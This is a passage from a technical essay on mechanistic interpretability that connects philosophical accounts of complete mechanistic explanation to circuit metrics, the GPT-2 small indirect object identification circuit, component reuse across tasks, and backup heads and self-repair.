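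In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan answered the critics by making relevance depend on a contrast. On their account, a request for an explanation has the form "Why is G the case rather than F?", and only details that bear on the difference between G and F count towards completeness. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the question of why Adam ate the apple to show how much the choice of alternative matters. Hunger could explain why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it on the tree, but not why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

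### Comparing a mechanism with its nearest alternative

In 2021, Matej Kohár and Beate Krickel accepted the contrast but objected to combining it with Craver and Kaplan's view that the explanation of a phenomenon is the mechanism itself, a thing in the world. The neuron peaks at 30 millivolts, but the comparison in "30 millivolts rather than more" is part of how someone represents that fact rather than a thing in the world. Kohár and Krickel conclude that completeness must be a property of descriptions. One mechanism can then have several complete explanations, each answering a different question.

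They also set out how to find the relevant differences. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, illustrate the procedure with a neuron whose action potential always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than at some higher value:

1. Identify the mechanism behind the actual peak, including all its parts, activities and organisation.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks.
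3. Pick out the one among them that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between those two that all the mechanisms from step 2 share.

The differences must be shared so that the explanation doesn't include accidental ones. The most similar mechanism might peak at 35 millivolts because of a peculiarity of its own, which wouldn't explain why the actual neuron stays below 50 or 70. Krickel and colleagues call the procedure an ideal, since real research is much messier.

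On this account, a complete explanation can leave out a part of the mechanism if that part does the same thing in the actual case and in the alternative. The explanation can also be quite abstract. For example, one hypothesis is that a signal passes from one group of neurons to another, rather than dying out, because the two groups are synchronised. The number of neurons and the length of their fibres vary from case to case, so they aren't part of the explanation, and adding them wouldn't make it more complete.

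Kohár and Krickel would take an explanation down only as far as the points where an intervention produces the phenomenon with the least effort. Krickel and colleagues concede that where to stop may depend on practical matters such as which experimental tools are available.

### The corrupted prompt sets the contrast

Every activation patching experiment contains a contrast of this kind, though none of these philosophers discusses patching. A researcher who patches between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts is asking why the model answers "Rome" rather than "Paris". One who patches from the Italian version of the sentence is asking why the model continues in English. Two researchers could therefore publish different circuits for the sentence "The Colosseum is in", and both circuits could be complete.

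This also makes the dispute about the constant head somewhat less urgent. The head writes the same vector on both prompts, so whether or not it is a component, it isn't part of the answer to "why Rome rather than Paris?" It does help explain why the model names the right city rather than attending to the wrong word, because the comparison there is with a run that lacks the head's output.

Mean ablation also sets a contrast, though a less obvious one. The alternative is what the model does when some of its components take their average values, and the model may never behave that way in normal use.

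With a single pair of prompts, a researcher can get only as far as step 3. The Louvre prompt is one way to make the network answer "Paris", and "The Eiffel Tower is in" is another. Suppose an early head responds to museums. It is active on the Louvre prompt but not on the Colosseum prompt, and patching it from the Louvre prompt moves the answer a little towards "Paris". On the Eiffel Tower prompt it is just as inactive as on the Colosseum prompt, so patching it from there has no effect. Step 4 therefore removes the museum head from the explanation but keeps a late head that writes "Paris" in both Paris runs. To explain "Rome rather than Paris" in general, researchers should patch from many prompts about Paris and keep the differences that recur.

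### Running the circuit on its own

A well-chosen contrast doesn't guarantee that the researcher has found all the differences. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, observes that philosophers ask for every relevant feature and a process with no missing steps, but don't specify how anyone could demonstrate either. He proposes that scientists simulate the parts they have described in a mathematical model and check whether it can produce the phenomenon. If it can't, the description probably lacks a part or a step. If it can, the described parts are sufficient, although a different set might be too.

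Interpretability researchers can run a similar test on the network itself by switching off everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues (2022) based three measures on this idea. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M over a dataset, and F(C) is the average with every component outside the circuit C mean-ablated. C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with a set of components K also ablated.

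- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for each component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the other members for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike to the same damage. Testing for this can reveal omissions that a faithfulness test misses. If a model has two separate routes to an answer, either of which is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them is still faithful. When testing minimality, the experimenter can remove other components from the circuit first, because removing a component may make no difference while the circuit still contains a substitute for it.

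A hypothetical model with six components illustrates how the measures work. A researcher has proposed a circuit made up of four of the components. One of the four is a bystander head, which the researcher included because zero-ablating it weakened the answer.

| Component | In the circuit? | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Relay head | Yes | None directly, but it brings the landmark's identity to the last word, where the writer head, the feed-forward layer and the reserve head need it |
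| Writer head | Yes | 5 |
| Feed-forward layer | Yes | 2 |
| Bystander head | Yes | 0 |
| Reserve head | No | 4 if the writer head is ablated, otherwise 0 |
| Minor head | No | 1, with or without the relay head |

The logit difference is the correct city's logit minus the other city's, averaged over equal numbers of Colosseum and Louvre prompts. With all six components ablated, the output no longer depends on the landmark, so the average is 0.

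The whole model scores 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and the isolated circuit scores 5 + 2 = 7, so the faithfulness gap is 1.

*Completeness.* The circuit has 16 subsets, including the empty one and the whole circuit. The gap is 1 for 12 of them, which is the contribution of the minor head. It is 5 for the other four, which contain the writer head but not the relay head. For example, if K is the writer head alone, the circuit falls to 2, but the model falls only to 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 because the reserve head takes over. A researcher who looked only at the isolated circuit would expect removing the writer head to cause a drop of 5 points, but the drop in the full model is 1.

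*Minimality.* With K empty, removing the relay head changes the circuit's score by 7, removing the writer head by 5 and removing the feed-forward layer by 2. Removing the bystander head does not change the score for any K, so the circuit should not include it.

If the reserve head replaces the bystander head, the circuit still has four components and still scores 7, but the completeness gap is 1 for every subset. The reserve head also passes the minimality test. Removing it from the intact circuit has no effect, but removing it after the writer head lowers the score from 6 to 2.

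### Scores between 0 and 1

Later researchers have divided faithfulness and completeness by the model's own performance, so that they can compare different tasks and models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these versions, where ∅ stands for the model with every component ablated and C̄ for everything outside the circuit:

Faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

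Completeness = (F(C̄) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because ablating the circuit should leave none of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested circuits for subject-verb agreement in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, which has to continue "The parents", for example, with "are" rather than "is". They ranked individual neurons in the feed-forward layers by their estimated effect on the logit difference, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to both ideal scores.

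The invented circuit also does well on these measures. Its faithfulness is 7/8 = 0.875. When the experimenter ablates the whole circuit, the reserve head remains intact but cannot contribute without the relay head, which has also been ablated. Only the minor head still contributes, so the completeness score is 1/8 = 0.125. The corrected circuit, with the reserve head in place of the bystander, has the same two scores, so they cannot be used to detect that the original circuit contains a useless head and lacks a backup.

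This is because the normalised scores correspond to only two of the 16 cases in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Their formula gives the faithfulness gap when K is empty, and the numerator of the normalised completeness score when K is the whole circuit. The reserve head makes a difference only when the writer head is off and the relay head is still on, which neither case includes. Testing every subset soon becomes impossible as circuits grow, since a circuit of 20 components has more than a million subsets, but testing a sample of them can reveal backups that the two normalised scores miss.

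### What the parts do

Running a circuit in isolation tests the whole set of parts together, whereas the inhibition, stimulation and top-down experiments each deal with one part at a time. The No De-Coupling theory also concerns sets, but it requires that nothing can change the phenomenon while leaving the set unchanged. A set can meet this requirement without being able to produce the behaviour alone.

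None of the three measures, however, tests the researcher's account of what the parts do. If the researcher had swapped the descriptions of the relay head and the writer head, every score above would be the same, because the experiment runs the network's own components however they are described. Baetu's simulation is stricter in this respect, because it contains only what scientists have put into it. An equivalent test for a network would replace each head with a short program that does what the researcher thinks the head does, then check whether the model still gives the right answers.

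The measures can miss errors about organisation for a similar reason. Ablating whole components leaves all the connections between the remaining ones in place, including any that the circuit diagram omits, so testing the diagram requires ablating connections as well. The scores also cover only the components the researcher counted as candidates. If the candidates are neurons in feed-forward layers and the attention heads run normally throughout, a perfect score doesn't show that the explanation can leave out the heads.

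Circuit completeness can conflict with explanatory completeness. Wang and colleagues' test requires the researcher to include the reserve head. But this head is inactive whenever the model is undamaged, so it fails the top-down experiment and plays no part in why the undamaged model answers "Rome" rather than "Paris". Craver's requirement that an explanation include only relevant components would exclude it. The head belongs in the explanation of a different phenomenon, which is how the model compensates for damage.

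### How complete does a circuit need to be?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, set the highest standard. For safety reasons, they want "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. Nobody can test a model on every input, so developers need to understand how it works well enough to anticipate what it will do in untested situations.

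One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label with the word "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability testing hadn't led anyone to expect this, and pointing out that the label influenced the output doesn't explain why it did. Researchers explained the mistake by looking inside the model, where they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The example is a good argument for looking inside a model but a weaker one for completeness, because finding one type of neuron was enough to explain the mistake, and that is far less than CLIP's entire functional structure.

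Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters most depends largely on what they want to know. Similarly, a researcher who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different decomposition from one who wants to detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge each decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, no single circuit diagram could completely explain a model, and Kästner and Crook's holistic explanation would have to consist of several partial explanations that fit together.

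Interpretability researchers have a similar disagreement. Leo Gao defends an ambitious programme that looks for circuits both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He is betting that deeper understanding will still hold when models change. Neel Nanda favours a pragmatic programme in which researchers work on real models, accept partial understanding and judge it by its usefulness.

The ambitious programme's slogan, "necessary and sufficient", translates fairly directly into the normalised scores. A circuit is sufficient if its faithfulness is near 1, and necessary if its completeness score is near 0. The invented circuit with the bystander head has scores close to both values, so the programme needs stricter tests than these. It would have to check subsets of the circuit for backups and useless members, and check separately what each part does.

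The pragmatic view fits well with Craver and Kaplan's contrasts, since an explanation that covers only a small part of a model can still completely answer a narrow question. But practical uses can require a very complete explanation. Suppose a developer removes the writer head to stop the invented model from naming cities. The logit difference falls only from 8 to 7, so the developer learns at once that the explanation is missing something. Such feedback can't reveal a gap that matters only on inputs nobody has tried, and those are the inputs that Kästner and Crook are worried about.

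## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit that covers every step from the names in the prompt to the answer. Other researchers have since tested new methods on this task, so there is now a lot of evidence about the same few attention heads.

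Wang and colleagues defined the phenomenon narrowly. The inputs are sentences from 15 templates that each introduce two people and then name one of them, the subject, again. The subject can be introduced first or second. The output is the model's preference for the other name over the subject's. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference between the two names averages 3.56, and the model ranks the correct name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

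### The algorithm and the heads

A simple algorithm is enough for the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps. They sort these heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject.

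| Class | Heads | Writes at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | Record there that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal a repeat |
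| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the last word | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | the last word | Take over the copying when the name movers are off |

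### Working back from the output

The researchers started at the logits and used path patching to find the heads that affect them, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their corrupted prompts had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. When they patched one head, they held all the others at their clean values but let the feed-forward layers recompute. Their term "direct effect" therefore includes anything the feed-forward layers do with a head's output.

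Patching the direct path to the logits identified five heads. Corrupting 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and corrupting 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. On average, 0.59 of the first three heads' attention goes to the indirect object. The more one of these heads attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit.

This suggested that the heads copy whatever they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, applied the matrix that determines what a head writes when it attends there, and converted the result into logits. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time for each name mover, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they reversed the matrix's sign, the figure was 98 per cent for the two negative heads, against 12 per cent for an average head.

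Copying doesn't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary". Where a head attends depends on how a query, computed at the position where the head writes, compares with a key at each earlier position. The researchers found the four S-inhibition heads by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. When they corrupted the paths from all four heads together, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". They didn't test the keys because they reasoned that the indirect object's name comes early in the sentence and so probably carries little information about the task.

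The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate these, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John" but its first occurrence is in Mary's old place. Patching from prompts like this one changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Using other names in the same positions reduced it only to 2.45. When both signals pointed to the wrong person it fell to −3.16. A simple sum fits all the results to within an average of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

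logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. "Name" is 1 if the name signal is correct, −1 if it is inverted, and 0 if the name is unrelated.

Path patching then traced the input that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John" back to the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these earlier heads with an altered position signal had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So the signal from these earlier heads mostly encodes where the subject's name occurred before.

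Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the duplicate token heads detect a match, or how the induction heads' output becomes a pointer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which breaks the heads' weights into smaller components, describes the circuit as a blueprint that leaves the underlying computations unexplained. "Induction head" is therefore partly a filler term in Craver's sense.

### The circuit's scores

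With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit's average logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it keeps 87 per cent of the performance. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the negative or backup name movers, comes within 0.1. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is the better explanation, even though it leaves out more of the model.

In the completeness test, the gap between the model and the circuit stayed small when the researchers removed any of ten random subsets of the circuit, or any whole class of heads. But when they built up subsets one head at a time with a search designed to expose differences, they found gaps as large as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. With those subsets removed, the circuit predicts the model's behaviour very poorly. One subset the search found consists of two name movers, two induction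 heads and a previous token head. The 13-head circuit, which had done worse on the easier tests, did about as badly on this one.

The circuit is therefore incomplete by the paper's own definition. Because the feed-forward layers run normally in both halves of the comparison, the missing contributions must come from the other 118 heads, or from the circuit's own heads at words where the circuit doesn't include them. These contributions would count against the circuit's explanatory completeness only if they matter in the undamaged model, and the test doesn't show whether they do or whether they matter only after damage.

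All 26 heads pass the minimality test, some of them barely. Two of the backup heads change the score by about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference. The test also counts changes in either direction. Head 9.6, the third name mover, passes because removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, which is no evidence that the head helps.

### Which conditions did the experiments test?

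Wang and colleagues didn't design their experiments around the philosophers' conditions. Sorting the experiments by the 2021 criterion gives this result:

| Parts | Inhibition | Stimulation | Top-down | Do the values match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Met on the direct path; ablating all three costs only 5 per cent | Not tested in 2022 | Met | Yes for patching, uncertain for averages |
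| S-inhibition heads | Met | Met as a group | Met | Yes |
| Duplicate token and induction heads | Met | Met as a group, for the position signal | Met | Yes |
| Negative name movers | The answer gets stronger | Not tested | Met | Yes for patching |
| First feed-forward layer | The answer reverses | Not tested | Not tested | Uncertain, as only averages were used |
| Later feed-forward layers | Little effect singly; the answer reverses if all are ablated | Not tested | Not tested | Uncertain, as only averages were used |

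The case for the S-inhibition heads is the strongest. Patching in their outputs from a prompt where Mary is the subject stops the model from answering "Mary" and makes it answer "John", as it would on that other prompt. The patch therefore serves as both an inhibition and a stimulation experiment, since it suppresses one answer and produces the other, and it uses values the heads normally produce. The recordings of attention supply the top-down evidence. The four heads together are constituents, but the only evidence for each head separately is the inhibition evidence from path patching.

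As with the kidneys, other components compensate when the *name movers* are removed. Ablating all three heads lowers the logit difference by only 5 per cent, so a plain inhibition experiment would suggest that they play almost no role. Path patching prevents this compensation by holding the other heads at their normal values. Under that restriction, the name movers have the largest positive effects of any heads.

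The 2022 study includes no stimulation experiment on these heads. The copying test comes closest, but it multiplies matrices outside the running model and assumes that the head gives all its attention to one name. He, Wu and colleagues ran a more suitable experiment in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026). They took head outputs at the last word from a donor prompt in which the other name is repeated, inserted them into the original run, and checked whether the model now preferred the donor's answer. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time contains three of the 144 heads.

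None of the name movers would therefore have passed a test that stimulated them one at a time and required each to be a reliable switch. The experiment doesn't show that the three heads needed are the three name movers, since the S-inhibition heads also write at the last word. Still, the path patching, attention and copying results agree well enough for us to count the name movers as constituents.

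The matching condition is unusually easy to check in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which swaps the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 between two prompts with the names exchanged. The doses range from 0.25 to 4, where 1 is a full swap. At a dose of 1, the heads write exactly what they would write on the other prompt. At higher doses they write more than that, so those results are weaker evidence of what the heads normally do.

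The duplicate token and induction heads affect the answer only through later heads. A researcher who traces a circuit like this one link at a time could include a head whose influence never reaches the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that if B depends on A and C depends on B, C need not depend on A. For example, if a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

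Wang and colleagues mostly avoided this mistake by measuring the effect on the logits at every step, not only on the next head. A second danger is that a head's effects along different routes may cancel. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads in the opposite direction to the values of those heads. But patching the whole output of the duplicate token and induction heads, with all routes open, still had most of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, so as a group these heads are constituents too.

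Whether the *negative name movers* belong in the explanation depends on how one states the phenomenon. Removing both from the isolated circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56. They help to explain why the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" isn't larger, but not why it prefers "Mary", since it does so in spite of them. Wang and colleagues measured the size of the preference, and the negative heads are constituents of the mechanism for that. They suggest that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, but they didn't test this.

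The study's largest omission is the first *feed-forward layer*. Ablating it alone makes the model prefer the subject's name. The averages that the researchers inserted can't show whether the layer is a constituent or a standing condition, and they patched only its direct path to the output, which bypasses every head. The layer is probably a constituent, because what it writes at a name depends on which name it is, so its output must differ between "John gave" and "Mary gave". The copying test also started from vectors that already included this layer's contribution. Patching the layer's output at the second name between two matched prompts would test directly whether it is a constituent.

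The role of the later feed-forward layers is unresolved. Ablating any one of them has little effect, but ablating all of them changes the logit difference to −1.1. They may share a function that any few of them can perform, or ablating them all may put the rest of the network into a state that never normally occurs. The "circuit of 26 heads" therefore specifies which attention heads matter, assuming the feed-forward layers are in place.

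None of these studies tested the top-down condition in its literal 2007 form on this circuit. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging circuits by neuroscientists' standards, describes the experiment as training the model until it can no longer do the task, then checking whether the name movers lose their copying structure. The studies also do not include the search for counterexamples that the No De-Coupling theory requires.

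### Heads that serve several tasks

*The Neuroscience Lens* also uses specificity as a criterion, meaning that a component should selectively affect the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It recommends testing this with a double dissociation, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice formalised in 1988. In a double dissociation, damage to region A impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. For circuits, a researcher would separately ablate the name circuit and the circuit for a different task, and measure performance on both tasks after each ablation.

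Much of the name circuit would probably fail this test if compared with the right task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model, and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. In that task, the prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. Among the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78 per cent) were the same, including heads that detect repeated words and heads that copy the answer.

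Reuse is compatible with the shared heads belonging to the name circuit. The philosophers' criteria all concern whether a part belongs to the mechanism *for a given phenomenon*, and none requires it to belong to only one. On a bicycle with a dynamo in its front hub, the turning of the wheel is part of how the bicycle moves and part of how the lamp lights. Reuse would refute only the stronger claim that the circuit is dedicated to indirect objects.

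Counting how many tasks suffer when a part is ablated can't distinguish a shared constituent from a standing condition, because removing either may damage many behaviours. But a shared constituent responds to the input of each task, whereas a standing condition, like the bicycle's frame, stays the same. A copying head, for example, writes a different name when the repeated name changes and a different colour when the question changes. To tell the two apart, researchers should patch between matched prompts within each task.

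*The Neuroscience Lens* blurs this distinction when it compares the residual stream at layer 0 to a factory's power line, which is necessary for every product but isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. The current is the same whatever the factory makes, but the stream at the second name holds a different vector for "John" than for "Mary", and the answer depends on that difference. The stream is therefore not a standing condition for this task, even though it is a bottleneck that many tasks share.

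Merullo and colleagues also found that the three inhibition heads are active on the coloured-objects task and attend to colour words, but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Patching them with other activations slightly improves the answer. These heads are constituents for the name task but contribute nothing useful to the colour task, at least as the model normally runs.

The researchers then forced these three heads and one negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence of what the heads can do, but it isn't evidence that they do it on this task, because the forced attention pattern doesn't match the natural one.

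Unlike its counterparts in GPT-2 small, the negative name mover in GPT-2 Medium helps the right answer on the name task, where it attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit. It has the largest effect of any head on this task. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) studies 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small as heads that support a remembered fact when it competes with copied text.

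Some tasks share little of the name circuit. In GPT-2 Medium, only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a later year ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17") also belong to the name circuit, as do 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming capital cities. This low overlap suggests that the circuits are somewhat specific to their tasks, but showing a double dissociation would also require the ablations. The overlap with the coloured-objects task also shrinks in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks share five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads that differ still copy.

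Counting shared heads may overstate how much two mechanisms have in common. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the matrix that controls where head 9.6 attends into separate directions and finds several functions in it, including one for the start of a sequence and another for prominent people or things. Two tasks could use the same head but rely on different directions within it.

### Other prompts

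Wang and colleagues used the circuit to look for prompts that would make the model fail. If the model relies on repetition to rule a name out, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces the two people and the part where John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Errors rose as predicted, but the algorithm would rule out both names on such prompts, and the model still ranked the correct name higher about three times in four, so something beyond the algorithm's three steps must contribute to its answer.

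Averages can also hide failures on ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's on all million pairs. The KL divergence is 0 if two distributions are identical. Here it averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 at worst. Many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the researchers suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit.

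This test is harsher than the original because it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just two names, and its corrupted prompts also differ in object and place. A large divergence means that the circuit explains the choice between two names much better than it explains the model's full prediction, though the circuit may still favour the right name.

The circuit also depends on the order of the names. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out which outputs from earlier in the network made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the subject or the indirect object came first, and the rest of the wording made little difference. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different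 signals in each.

When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. If the descriptions are right, the name movers' keys carry information about the task in half of the prompts, contrary to what Wang and colleagues assumed when they left the keys untested.

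It also means that the original experiments didn't fully meet the requirement of a stable context, because they averaged over both orders. Repeating the patching separately for each order would meet it.

Two different circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a sequence-copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of words. Franco and colleagues' groups differ in the signals that pass between heads as well as in the connections, which is stronger evidence for different mechanisms. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would still be worthwhile.

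*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) approaches the question without dividing the model into heads. It looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream at the second mention of the subject and at the last word, the two places where the duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads write. Intervening on those directions inverted the answer in six models, including GPT-2 small, on 27 new sentence frames with 40 new names. In the 2022 circuit, a signal about the repeated name forms at its second mention and then controls the choice at the last word. That outline therefore holds for sentences that Wang and colleagues never tried, even if the signals reaching a particular head vary.

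## Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small barely weakens the model's preference for the right name, because the eight backup name movers then copy the name more strongly.

Whether a backup head belongs to the mechanism for naming the right person depends largely on whether it contributes when the network runs normally or only when another head is disabled. Hospitals can have either kind of backup power. One hospital may draw all the time on two power lines, either of which could carry the whole load, while another draws on one line and keeps a generator that starts only when the line fails. The lights stay on in both hospitals when a line is cut, even though only the first was already using its backup.

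### Measuring self-repair

A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. If nothing later in the network responded to an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what happens and this expectation:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

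Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement has none, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means something later in the network has made up for three fifths of the lost direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already found such responses in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after they ablated attention layer 18. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later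 layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The 70 per cent also includes a response that involves no substitute. Late feed-forward layers often lower the logit of the model's leading answer, and they lowered it less after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output y = x + f, where x is a component's contribution, normally equal to u, and f is a later component's response to it:

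- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is 0 whether or not x is ablated.
- **Substitution:** f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u whether or not x is ablated.

Ablating x can leave the output unchanged either because a backup component substitutes for it or because later layers stop suppressing the answer. The later response tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, with 92 per cent of the variance explained. Almost all of the response there came from feed-forward layers that stopped suppressing the answer, so the clearest case of the Hydra effect involved little substitution.

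### Repair without a substitute

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair came from the rescaling step that models apply before computing logits. The model divides the final vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector longer. Ablating the head shortens it, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number, S′. For a head that affects only the final vector,

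Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token has a logit of 15, ΔDE is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Self-repair is then 0.29, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough indication.

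They traced another part of the self-repair to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair. Each feed-forward layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in more than 40 per cent of the cases studied, a single neuron in the last layer restored at least a tenth of a head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

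Neither process gives a researcher a reason to add a substitute to a circuit. The erasing neuron may still belong in the explanation because it helps determine the size of the logit in the undamaged model, as the negative name movers do.

### Finding the heads that take over

Since a backup may do little until other heads fail, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for heads that become more important after an ablation. The researcher first supplies a set of primary heads, such as the three name movers. The method then scores every other head u by the growth in its ablation effect:

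growth(u) = effect of ablating u with the primary heads gone − effect of ablating u in the intact model

Gong and colleagues measure an effect by the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on likely tokens. The logit difference is enough to show the idea. In the invented model described earlier, the whole network scores 8, the writer head contributes 5, and the reserve head contributes 4 if the writer head is ablated. With the writer head as the primary set, the scores are:

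| Component | Loss in the intact model | Loss with the writer head gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay head | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Feed-forward layer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Minor head | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bystander head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve head | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The relay head matters most in both conditions but gets the lowest score. The reserve head ranks level with the bystander by loss in the intact model, and behind the relay head by loss after the damage.

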